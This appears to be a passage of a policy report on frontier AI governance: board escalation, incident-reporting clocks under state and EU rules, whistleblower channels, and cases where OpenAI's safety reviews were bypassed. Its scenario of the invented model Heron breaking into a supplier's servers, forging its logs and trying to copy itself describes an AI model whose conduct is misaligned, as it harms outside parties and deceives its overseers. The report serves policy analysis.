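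A board that learns of a problem late also has fewer options. It can still take a model off the market, but it can't recover weights that someone has already stolen because a safeguard was weak.

Escalation also has drawbacks. Directors work part-time, and if they had to approve every model update, they would probably start approving updates without reviewing them. A company could instead notify the board and wait a few days before acting. Anthropic's 2025 policy came close to this. It required management to share a decision to deploy before going ahead, but it set no minimum wait.

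### Triggers and deadlines inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have published these triggers:

| What happens | Who must learn of it | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has publicly analyzed | The public | On release |
| Anthropic determines that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks | The public | 30 days after the determination |
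| Anthropic's executives approve a Risk Report | Board and LTBT | "Promptly" |
| Anthropic confirms a breach of its policy that involves a material safety risk | Board | "Promptly" |
| Anthropic misses a goal in its safety roadmap | The public, through the next Risk Report | Up to about six months |
| OpenAI identifies a possible safety incident | "Appropriate internal teams" | None published |
| OpenAI determines that the law requires it to report an incident | The authorities | The legal deadline |
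| OpenAI makes a material change to its Frontier Governance Framework | The Safety and Security Committee (SSC), the Irish subsidiary's board and the public | 30 days for the public; none published for the other two |

The 30-day period for internal models starts when Anthropic determines that the risks are significantly greater, so a model can be in use for more than 30 days before the analysis is due. If engineers began using a model on June 1 and the company took until July 15 to make that determination, the analysis would be due on August 14, after 74 days of use.

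The rule is also limited to risks from misalignment and automated research. If an internal model became much better at designing biological weapons, Anthropic would not have to produce an analysis until it released the model. Waiting until release is defensible if the main worry is misuse by customers, but someone could steal the weights before then.

Anthropic's Risk Reports must cover any internal model that the company is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research", so management can't leave out such a model by judging its risks to be ordinary. The 30-day rule uses nearly the same test but does not include this requirement.

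Missed goals can be reported more slowly. Anthropic publishes its goals for improving its safeguards in a Frontier Safety Roadmap, and must disclose any it misses in its next Risk Report. It calls these goals public targets rather than "hard commitments", and promises to try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. The board and the LTBT receive the roadmap, but the policy does not require anyone to warn them that the company is about to miss a goal.

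#### OpenAI's incident response plan

OpenAI has an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, which it has summarized in its Frontier Governance Framework. The process works roughly as follows:

1. Someone notices a possible incident. The first sign may come from automated monitoring, an employee, a user, a regulator or the press.
2. Staff decide whether it counts as a safety incident and how severe it is, and notify the relevant teams.
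3. A response team contains the damage and looks for the cause.
4. Staff analyze whether any law requires a report. If so, they gather information from the investigation and send it "within the required deadlines".
5. The company fixes the underlying problem and may hold a retrospective.

OpenAI's plan uses broader definitions than the law, so staff should also examine incidents too small to report. But the summary does not specify who rates severity, or how severe an incident must be before the chief executive or the SSC hears of it. OpenAI has a 30-minute limit for pausing dangerous activity during training and testing, but has published no comparable limit for telling the directors.

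A company could also easily miss a 72-hour deadline if it finishes investigating why a model misbehaved before considering its legal duties, since the investigation may take weeks.

### What the laws require of internal governance

The three state laws require a company to describe its own arrangements and follow them, but they do not dictate who decides whether a model is safe. The EU's code goes further and assigns specific duties to particular kinds of people, though it also does not specify who must approve a release.

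| Law or code | Duty on internal governance | Does it dictate who decides? |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework that covers "internal governance practices" | No |
| New York, RAISE Act | The same, described "in detail" | No |
| Illinois, SB 315 | The same from 2028, plus an audit that looks at the power of senior staff | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Give four kinds of responsibility to suitable people and bodies | Partly: it separates oversight from product work |

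#### California

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes its main duties on large frontier developers, which are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Each must publish a framework on ten subjects, including how it reviews its risk assessments and safeguards when it decides to deploy a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it institutes "internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

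A company must describe a review, but the reviewer need not have the power to refuse. According to a committee analysis for the California State Assembly, the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these disclosures. A company could presumably comply by truthfully stating that its chief executive decides everything alone.

The law has more force when a company's framework makes specific commitments. A large developer that breaks its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which only the attorney general can seek. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to keep them vague. It would be hard to prove that Google had bypassed "the appropriate governance function", because Google has not identified that function.

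A developer also has 30 days after making a material change to its framework to publish the change and the reasons for it. A company that expects to break one of its rules may therefore be able to remove the rule first and disclose the change afterward.

#### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 with amendments that brought it closer to California's law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*). Enforcement begins in January 2027 (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law*).

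The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), repeats California's phrase about internal governance. But it requires a company to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each subject, while California's law requires a description of how it "approaches" them. A regulator might use New York's wording to challenge a framework that doesn't name its decision-makers.

New York also requires large developers to file a statement naming three people the government can contact with questions. These people need no authority over safety decisions, so the filing would not show who approved a model. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the filings, and it may consider further reporting requirements. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

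Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The duty to publish and follow a framework starts a year later. The law, formally titled the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* by the Illinois General Assembly, requires an independent auditor to assess each large developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the requirements.

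The law doesn't define how much power "empowerment" requires. An auditor could report that a company's chief executive routinely ignored its safety officer, but the company would not clearly have broken the law. A version of the Illinois bill from before its enactment set the same maximum fines as New York.

#### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to manage systemic risk. They can follow the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) or comply in another way, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk about the Code, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, xAI and OpenAI among the signatories but does not mention Meta.

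Under the code's eighth commitment, a company must define four kinds of responsibility and give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power. The Commission presumes that a large company has defined them properly if it does the following:

- **Oversight:** A board committee or another suitable independent body oversees how the company manages risk.
- **Ownership:** Executives who run research or products manage the risks that their own work creates.
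- **Support and monitoring:** At least one other executive, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors this work and conducts risk assessments. This person must not also run research or product development.
- **Assurance:** Someone such as a head of internal audit checks whether the system works and reports to the overseers.

This is the only one of the four texts with a commitment meant to separate the people who build models from those who check them. If Jared Kaplan is still Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), he would probably not qualify for the monitoring role, because he is also the company's chief science officer. Anthropic may have given that role to someone else, or it may meet the commitment another way. OpenAI's public framework assigns oversight in the EU to the Irish subsidiary's board but does not name who holds the other three responsibilities.

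CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, described the code's safety chapter as going "far beyond current industry practices". But the chapter leaves a large gap on who decides. A company could fill all four roles and still let its head of products approve a release over its chief risk officer's objections.

Like some boards, regulators learn about a model's risks late. Signatories must give the European AI Office an unredacted report on those risks by the time the model goes on sale, or sometimes up to 15 business days later if they provide an interim report. They do not need the office's approval to release the model, but the office can use the Commission's powers to demand information and order recalls, which have been in force since August 2, 2026.

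### The reporting clocks

| | California | New York | EU Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock starts when | The developer discovers the incident | The developer determines that an incident occurred, or learns facts that support a reasonable belief that it did | The developer becomes aware of its model's involvement |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | 24 hours | No separate deadline |
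| Report goes to | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |
| Follow-up | Optional | Optional | At least every four weeks, then a final report |

Illinois also allows 72 hours, but the period starts only when the developer has facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In all three states, the 24-hour warning goes to an authority appropriate to the danger, such as the police. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a developer can amend its report if it later learns more.

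The three states define a "critical safety incident" in the same way. It can be any of these:

- theft of, tampering with or unauthorized access to a model's weights that results in death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
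- a model's use of deception to escape its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

The EU's deadlines depend on the type of harm. A developer has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights. It must report even if it only reasonably suspects that its model was a cause. It is odd that developers get more time to report a death than a cybersecurity breach, though a breach may still be spreading while the company investigates.

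### One incident under three laws

Suppose Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, is sold in California, New York and the EU, and its developer is large enough for all three sets of rules to apply. The developer also uses Heron to write software.

On Monday, March 1, 2027, an automated monitor shows that Heron has used a stolen password to break into a German supplier's servers. On Wednesday at 5 p.m., investigators find that Heron forged its activity logs to hide the break-in and was trying to copy itself elsewhere. Nobody had set this up as a test, and nobody was hurt. On Monday, March 8, the company's safety advisory group formally determines that this was a critical safety incident.

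| Rules | Event that starts the clock | Report due |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Evidence on March 1 that Heron carried out a serious breach | Saturday, March 6 |
| New York | Evidence on March 3 of deception | Saturday, March 6, at 5 p.m. |
| California | Discovery, most naturally on March 3 | Thursday, March 18 |

In New York, the company could not safely wait for its advisory group's determination, because the earlier evidence had already started a reporting period. The determination would start another, but the provision on earlier evidence would achieve little if a company could always choose the later date. California's law doesn't define when a developer "discovers" an incident, so the company might argue that it did so on March 8, which would move the deadline to March 23.

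The EU report would also need more detail. The company would describe the victim, the chain of events, Heron's role and its own response. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that if some information is missing, the company records that fact and reports what it knows. The company would add a root cause analysis later, and the final report would be due within 60 days of resolving the incident. California and New York ask for little more than the date, a short description, the reason the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use.

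Small changes in the facts would alter the reporting duties. If Heron had broken in without hiding anything, the incident would probably fall outside all four parts of the states' definition, because it caused no injuries or catastrophic damage. Only the EU would then require a report. If the supplier's servers controlled hospital equipment and patients were in immediate danger, the company would have to warn a suitable authority in each state within 24 hours.

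Officials in California and New York must review the report and can pass it to other parts of government, but neither law's reporting rules let them order the company to switch Heron off.

The company's directors might know less than the regulators. If its incident plan resembled OpenAI's public summary, staff would have to inform New York by Saturday evening but would have no fixed deadline for telling the board. Anthropic's policy also has no general rule for telling the board about incidents, and requires prompt notice only when the company confirms a report that someone broke the policy. Anthropic handles its extra legal duties in separate documents, which may fill this gap.

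### Decisions that nobody has to report

Many of these duties begin only after a company reaches an unwelcome conclusion about itself. Anthropic's 30-day deadline applies only if it finds that an internal model is significantly riskier. It must also arrange an external review if a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that Anthropic itself concludes has crossed the threshold for automated research. Such duties can start late even if no one acts in bad faith.

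New York and Illinois partly solve this problem for incidents. A court could later ask what facts the company had and whether they supported a reasonable belief that an incident had occurred, regardless of what the company concluded at the time. The developers' frameworks could borrow this test, or tie a deadline to an event that is easy to date, such as a model starting to do research without supervision.

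Negative findings are harder to catch because staff often don't have to tell anyone above them when they decide that a model is below a threshold, an update is too small to need a full assessment, or an incident is not reportable. The same applies when Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) interprets an unclear rule. These decisions deserve some attention from directors, because each can remove the need for a later report. A board could read a monthly list of the borderline decisions in perhaps an hour.

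California and New York can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework and forbid materially false statements about compliance, but neither state's law includes a general duty to report a breach. Smaller frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, but only large developers can be penalized for failing to do so. If a model was trained with fewer than 10^26 operations, California encourages but does not require its developer to report an incident, however capable the model is.

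The EU's code partly remedies this. Signatories must keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessments, and these should include decisions not to act. But they only have to give this information to the AI Office if it asks.

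## How can staff report that a framework is being broken?

Employees of Anthropic and OpenAI can anonymously report a suspected breach of their company's safety framework, and California law protects some of them if they go to the state's attorney general instead. But an internal report may go to someone who helped make the disputed decision. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves decisions to release models and by default also investigates complaints that the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy.

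### Anthropic's process

Anthropic first published its noncompliance policy in December 2025. It gave staff a revised version in February 2026 and posted it on March 24, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes. The process works like this:

1. An employee who is unsure whether something breaks the RSP can make an informal inquiry. Anthropic added this option in February.
2. An employee who suspects a breach can file a formal report by email or through an anonymous hotline.
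3. The compliance team reads the report and decides where it should go.
4. The RSO investigates, unless the report is about the RSO.
5. If the investigation confirms the breach, Anthropic corrects it. The company documents the report and its findings in either case.
6. The board gets an update every quarter on all reports, including those that Anthropic did not confirm.

The informal inquiry is useful because many employees would hesitate to accuse a colleague over a rule they only half understand. But the duties to investigate, document and inform the board apply to reports, so an inquiry that gets a reassuring answer may leave no record.

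The policy covers only breaches of the RSP. AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an early assessment by a nonprofit that supports AI whistleblowers, notes that Anthropic handled other misconduct under policies it had not published. AIWI also thought outside research partners could probably use the channel, which would matter if an evaluator noticed a breach that staff missed.

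### When the RSO investigates the RSO's own decision

Suppose the developer of Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, uses Anthropic's reporting process. The developer's designated officer has decided that the words "before deployment" do not cover use by 3,000 employees. An engineer thinks this broke the framework and files a report.

By default, the report would go to the officer who made the decision, who could close the case by repeating the original interpretation.

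Anthropic makes an exception for reports about "the conduct of the RSO", but the engineer's report might not qualify, because it could easily describe an unsafe use of Heron without mentioning the RSO. The RSP doesn't specify who decides whether a report is about the RSO. If the compliance team applied the exception only to serious personal misconduct, such as hiding test results, the RSO would still handle nearly every dispute about interpretation.

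Even when the exception applies, the report may stay within management. Under the December 2025 version of the noncompliance policy, reports about the RSO went to Anthropic's president. Version 3.4 of the RSP requires at least one recipient to be a board member. But the president, Daniela Amodei, who is the chief executive's sister, was also a director as of October 2026, so sending the report to her alone would satisfy both rules. A better rule would require at least one recipient to be a director who does not work for the company.

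Anthropic has other safeguards in the RSP, but each leaves something open:

| Safeguard | What it leaves open |
|---|---|
| Staff can choose who receives a report, and the choices include an executive who does not report to the RSO | The executive may still hand the case to the RSO for investigation |
| Staff can report anonymously | If only four people know about a skipped test, the RSO may guess who reported it |
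| The board gets quarterly updates | A complaint could wait almost three months, and the RSP doesn't specify who writes the update |
| The board hears promptly of a confirmed breach that involves a material safety risk | The investigator has to confirm the breach first |
| A third party reviews compliance about once a year | The review covers procedure, not whether decisions were right |

The practical case for letting the RSO investigate is that the RSO knows the policy better than anyone and can fix a simple mistake the same day. A lawyer or director would probably have to ask the RSO what the rule meant. But Anthropic could still use the RSO's knowledge by having the RSO explain the decision to an investigator who had no part in it.

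The exception also covers only complaints about the RSO. The RSP has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive, and Anthropic does not promise to send the quarterly updates to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees might be more willing than management to pursue a complaint.

### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI

In its Raising Concerns Policy, OpenAI (2026) separates "misconduct" from "AI safety concerns". The difference matters because only misconduct leads to a formal investigation.

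A misconduct investigator gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether someone broke a law or a company policy. OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and normally gives an update within 30 days.

OpenAI lists noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework as an example of a safety concern. The compliance team reviews these concerns with subject-matter experts, mainly to check whether "the right decision makers" are acting on enough information. It may then escalate a concern to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group or the Safety and Security Committee, or conclude that the right people have already dealt with it. OpenAI promises to tell the employee who raised it when the review ends, but sets no deadline for the review.

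This approach suits a disagreement about whether a safeguard is good enough, since reasonable experts can differ, but it is less suitable when someone has skipped a required test. OpenAI counts *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, but an employee who discovers a missing test often can't know whether a colleague skipped it on purpose.

If Heron's engineer worked at OpenAI, the compliance team might find that the right officer had made the decision with enough information, and close the case. The engineer could then contact the attorney general, but OpenAI's policy describes no internal appeal.

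Google DeepMind has made more specific promises, although it has not published its full whistleblowing policy. In survey answers to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, the company said its policy covers breaches of its safety framework (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). It said it acknowledges reports within seven days, gives updates within 30 and reaches an outcome within 90. If it misses a deadline, the employee may escalate the report inside the company or go to a regulator.

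xAI's answers described a much weaker policy, which covered violations of law but not breaches of the company's own safety framework. Employees could report to a manager, the legal department, human resources or a government authority, and xAI set no deadlines for handling reports.

The survey records what companies say about themselves, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges in its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) that it can't independently verify individual company claims. Google's history is a reason for caution, because the institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes repeated conflicts there between managers and employees who raised ethical or scientific objections.

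None of the companies' written whistleblowing policies scored very well. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave Google an average of 4.9, OpenAI 4.8, Anthropic 4.7, Meta 2.2 and xAI 1.0, with a maximum of 10 on any criterion. Anthropic and OpenAI have since revised their policies.

### What California law adds

SB 53 protects "covered employees", whose work involves assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company that the developer has broken the law. They are also protected if they report a reasonable belief that the company's work poses a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk.

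Large developers must also meet several requirements, which AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) compares with OpenAI's policy:

- They must give covered employees an anonymous way to report inside the company.
- They must update the person who reported every month during an investigation.
- They must tell officers and directors about reports every quarter, with a separate process if a report accuses senior leaders.
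- They must remind employees of their rights every year, or keep a notice on display.

AIWI found that OpenAI's policy included the anonymous channel but did not explicitly promise the other three. OpenAI may still do these things in practice. AIWI also gave OpenAI credit for not limiting the channel to particular employees, which suggests that the company may treat all staff as covered.

At a company with a narrower view, a product engineer who happened to see a breach might not count as a covered employee. An older state law, section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code, could help. It protects employees in general when they report a violation of any law, either to a government agency or inside the company, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier* (2025). Since SB 53 requires large developers to follow the framework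 they publish under it, a report that a company has broken that framework may also be protected.

An employee needs to know which document contains the broken promise. Anthropic and OpenAI address SB 53 in documents separate from the RSP and the Preparedness Framework, so a company that breaks a promise found only in one of those frameworks may not be violating the law. OpenAI promises not to punish anyone who raises such a breach in good faith, but AIWI warns that an employee may not be able to enforce a company's promise in court.

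### The non-disparagement agreements of 2024

In May 2024, Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign non-disparagement agreements, which forbid them to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose equity they had already earned. For many of them, that equity was most of what they had earned at OpenAI. After the report, OpenAI said it was removing some of the more onerous language, according to Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*.

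In June, current and former AI company employees published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about the risks of AI. VentureBeat's *More OpenAI researchers slam company on safety, call for right to warn* lists its four demands:

- Companies should not enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, or retaliate against people for it.
- Staff should have a verifiably anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent organizations.
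- Companies should let staff discuss risks publicly as long as they protect trade secrets.
- Companies should not retaliate against someone who shares confidential information about risks after other methods have failed.

OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a Safety and Security Committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). These measures only partly met the second demand, because hotline reports go to company staff rather than directly to the board or an independent organization.

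OpenAI has since met much of the first demand. By November 2025 it had told the Future of Life Institute that it no longer used non-disparagement clauses, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other. It has not accepted the fourth demand. It still forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, apart from legally protected disclosures, and cites national security as a reason (OpenAI, 2026). A former employee may therefore be allowed to say publicly that a release is unsafe but not to disclose the evidence.

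Anthropic had a similar problem on a smaller scale. In July 2024, Sam McCandlish, then the RSO, acknowledged that some of the company's severance agreements had contained non-disparagement clauses. Some agreements also left it unclear whether people could mention these clauses. Anthropic began to remove these terms and promised not to enforce old ones against anyone who wanted to raise safety concerns.

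The RSP now rules out non-disparagement obligations that could discourage current or former employees, or job candidates, from raising safety concerns publicly. If Anthropic does use a non-disparagement clause, the person must remain free to raise safety concerns and to disclose that the clause exists. Disclosure is important because outsiders who don't know that an agreement requires a former employee's silence may mistake it for a lack of criticism. The promise doesn't cover criticism on other subjects, and the boundary may be hard to draw. For example, a former employee who says that executives rushed a launch to please investors is criticizing both the company's safety and its management.

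### Do staff use these channels?

Very little public evidence shows how often staff report breaches or what happens afterwards. AIWI wrote in December 2025 that no AI company had published reports on how its whistleblowing system was used and what resulted.

The best-documented breaches are four lapses that Anthropic disclosed in October 2024, after reviewing its own first year under the RSP. It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline, and in one area it had designed its tests without a required safety margin, meant to cover a sixfold increase in a model's effective scale. The other two, described earlier, were the replacement of its placeholder autonomy tests and the missing techniques for drawing out a model's abilities.

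Anthropic judged that all four lapses posed minimal risk, and a three-day delay is hardly alarming. It said the extra time had produced better evaluations, then extended the interval from three months to six. That change may have been sensible, but a company that reviews its own breaches can decide that the rule was at fault. These lapses were fairly easy to identify because someone could compare the tests with the written requirements. A badly reasoned finding that a model is safe would be much harder to spot this way.

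The only public figure on the number of reports is zero, and it covers one company and one type of risk. In 2025, METR asked Anthropic whether any whistleblowing had concerned Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Anthropic answered that it had received no reports of RSP noncompliance related to sabotage risks or safeguards against them, according to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). The figure doesn't cover complaints about biological weapons, late evaluations or anything else in the policy. It could mean that staff saw nothing wrong, or that those who did chose not to report it.

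METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers with employees directly. It asked Anthropic to let staff see the company's answers to a list of factual questions, and got permission to interview employees who had not seen them. By the time it published its review, METR had interviewed only one employee and found no substantial inconsistencies. It learned more from its written questions. Training that puts pressure on a model's written reasoning could teach the model to hide its intentions, and Anthropic had first indicated that this pressure was negligible. After METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. As far as the public record shows, no staff complaint had prompted this correction.

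According to *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, many of the current and former insiders interviewed for it did not know, understand or trust their company's system, which may help explain the lack of reports. One felt uncomfortable even asking about it. The appeal gives no figures in its account of these interviews, and people who agree to discuss whistleblowing with campaigners may be unusually worried about it.

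Staff also have reason to fear retaliation. AIWI cites figures from the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which rewards people who report financial wrongdoing. About 75% of successful whistleblowers reported internally first, as did 95% of those in documented retaliation cases. These figures describe different groups. If they described the same one, people who reported internally would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as those who didn't, but the real difference could be much smaller or larger. Still, it makes sense that an employer is more likely to punish someone it knows has complained.

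Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that an unnamed AI company sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign.

An anonymous survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University may provide better evidence on trust. In it, staff at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and Meta can say which channels they know about and what stops them from speaking up. AIWI has promised a report but does not plan to compare the companies, so the results may not show whether staff trust an officer like Anthropic's RSO more or less than a compliance team like OpenAI's.

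## When have safety bodies been bypassed or overruled?

In the clearest reported case, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-4 on users in India in 2022 without clearance from a safety board it had set up with OpenAI. In November 2023, OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, but he returned within days after staff revolted and investors applied pressure. In May 2024, OpenAI reportedly gave its safety team less than a week to test GPT-4o before launch.

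Some of the evidence comes from sworn testimony in the 2026 trial *Musk v. Altman*. Other claims come from anonymous sources in the press, who may be right but face no penalty if they are wrong.

| Episode | Rule or power at stake | Who decided otherwise | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 test in India, 2022 | A joint safety board reviews systems before release | Microsoft | Press investigation |
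| Review of a later OpenAI model | The safety board's review | Altman, by one account, though the review went ahead | Sworn testimony |
| Dismissal of Altman, 2023 | The board can dismiss the chief executive | Staff and investors | Sworn testimony and press reports |
| GPT-4o, 2024 | An advisory group reviews safety reports before executives decide | Management, by setting the schedule | Unnamed sources |
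| Cybersecurity tests, 2026 | Unclear who could stop a test | On-call staff, who let it continue | OpenAI's own account |

### The Deployment Safety Board

OpenAI and Microsoft, one of its main investors, created the Deployment Safety Board to review AI systems before release. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* summarizes an April 2026 New Yorker investigation, which found that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test, so Microsoft was the one that ignored the board.

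The New Yorker's reporters drew on more than 100 interviews and internal documents, including memos by Dario Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist. This is much stronger evidence than a single anonymous tip, but readers can't tell which documents support the claim about India. Amodei's memos probably don't, since he left OpenAI in 2020. In *OpenAI #16*, Mowshowitz treats the investigation as confirmation of a story that was already circulating, but both versions may come from the same people.

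Windows Central reports that Altman was "in attendance" but did not share the information, apparently with OpenAI's directors. It also reports that OpenAI's lead counsel rejected the allegations, but does not make clear whether the denial covered the test itself or only the claim about Altman. TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* reports that the test was one of the warning signs that led the directors to dismiss Altman the following year.

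The episode shows a weakness of any joint board. Microsoft already had a working copy of the model, so the board could stop the test only if Microsoft followed its decision or had signed a contract that made ignoring that decision expensive.

#### Did a later model need the board's approval?

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, described the other dispute about the Deployment Safety Board in a recorded deposition. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had decided a new model did not need to go through the board. She said this was false, according to AI Directory. OpenAI executive Jason Kwon had given her a different account, and she sent the model to the board anyway.

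If her account is right, nobody bypassed the board that time. But the review happened only because a senior executive doubted what Altman had told her and checked with a colleague. A more junior employee might have believed Altman without checking.

Murati's evidence is stronger than the reporting on India because she gave it under penalty of perjury, as Futurism's *Under Oath* notes, but it is still one person's memory of a conversation. She knew that Altman's version differed from Kwon's, which could mean that Altman lied, that he misunderstood the lawyers, or that he and Kwon were describing different advice. Murati also now runs a competing AI company, Thinking Machines Lab.

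OpenAI responded to the lawsuit in general terms, saying that Elon Musk mainly wanted to undermine a competitor to his company, xAI. That is a reason to be wary of Musk's claims, but it does not address Murati's claims.

Even a model that went through the safety board may not have been reviewed very rigorously. Helen Toner, an OpenAI director until November 2023, said in her deposition that making AI models was "more like alchemy than chemistry". Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge, reports that Toner said the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time.

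### The dismissal of Sam Altman

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI's nonprofit used its power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying publicly only that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Insiders Claim Sam Altman is Lying, Manipulative, and Untrustworthy* reports that he returned within days, after a staff revolt and pressure from powerful backers, including Microsoft.

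At the trial, witnesses gave several reasons for the dismissal:

- Toner and Tasha McCauley, another former director, described concerns about Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight.
- Sutskever, who was also on the board, said he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.
- Murati, who briefly replaced Altman, worried that he was "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another", as Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* reports.

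On the other side, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that nobody had given him a clear reason for Altman's dismissal, and suggested there may have been "some jealousy" on the board. Bret Taylor, the board's current chair, said that Altman "has done a great job as CEO", according to The Slop, a news site. Taylor's praise is compatible with the former directors' account, because a chief executive can run a company well and still keep information from its board.

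Altman had replied in a blog post on April 11, 2026, a few weeks before the trial. He acknowledged mistakes, including avoiding conflict during the dispute with the board (AI Directory).

The jury's advisory verdict favored OpenAI, and the judge adopted it and dismissed Musk's claims (KTVU's *Live updates*). Those claims were about whether OpenAI had abandoned its charitable purpose, so the court didn't have to decide whether the directors had good reason to dismiss Altman in 2023.

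#### Why the board could not make its decision last

The directors had the legal power to remove Altman but could not make anyone stay under his replacement. Some of the people who helped bring him back shared the directors' concerns. Murati supported his return because she believed the company was at "catastrophic risk" of falling apart, according to Particle's *Mira Murati Testifies Sam Altman Misled Her on Safety Review*.

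Safety researcher Rosie Campbell had safety reasons for signing the staff letter calling for Altman's reinstatement. She told the jury she feared that without him OpenAI's employees would end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about AI safety (Sarkari Forms, reposting coverage of the trial).

The directors might have done better if they had explained why they removed Altman. Employees were told only that he had not been candid, which gave them little to weigh against the possible collapse of their company. A board that removes a chief executive without a convincing explanation should expect resistance, and the employees' revolt was also a kind of check, since boards can be wrong.

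A board might still be able to stop a release, even though the directors failed to remove Altman. Trying to remove him threatened everyone's job and the value of their shares. Delaying one model by a month would threaten much less, and few engineers would resign over it. But the attempt probably weakened the directors' strongest power over Altman, because everyone had seen them use it and fail.

Toner and McCauley left the board. Six months later, OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which initially included Altman himself.

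### GPT-4o and the launch party

By the time OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024, it had published the first version of its Preparedness Framework. Tong reported in *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* that an advisory group would review safety reports and send them to the executives, who would decide, and to the board.

OpenAI reportedly sent invitations to the GPT-4o launch party before its safety team had run the tests, and the team then had to finish them in under a week. Windows Central's *OpenAI reportedly sent RSVPs for GPT-4o's launch party even before testing began* cites unnamed sources for this account. A spokesman acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for the safety team but denied that OpenAI had cut corners.

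Both accounts could be true. A team that works long enough hours can run every planned test in a week, but it will have little time to investigate a strange result or repeat a test that went wrong.

The launch date also seems to have had little to do with the model. Fortune (2024) described the launch as timed to draw attention away from Google, which was due to present new chatbot features later that week. If so, Google's schedule determined how much time OpenAI's testers had.

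The Decoder suggested that the schedule was short either because OpenAI was reckless or because its management thought concerns about current AI were exaggerated. Another possibility is that management took the dangers of future models seriously but thought GPT-4o was too similar to earlier models to need long tests. That view might have been reasonable, but the way to check it was to test the model.

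None of these accounts mentions executives overruling an advisory group's request for a delay. But a fixed launch date limits what such a group can realistically ask for. Heron, the imaginary model from the first section, needed a six-week study with volunteers. If the company had already invited guests to a launch party the following week, asking for the study would have meant forcing a public cancellation. Some members of the advisory group would probably have decided that the automated tests were enough.

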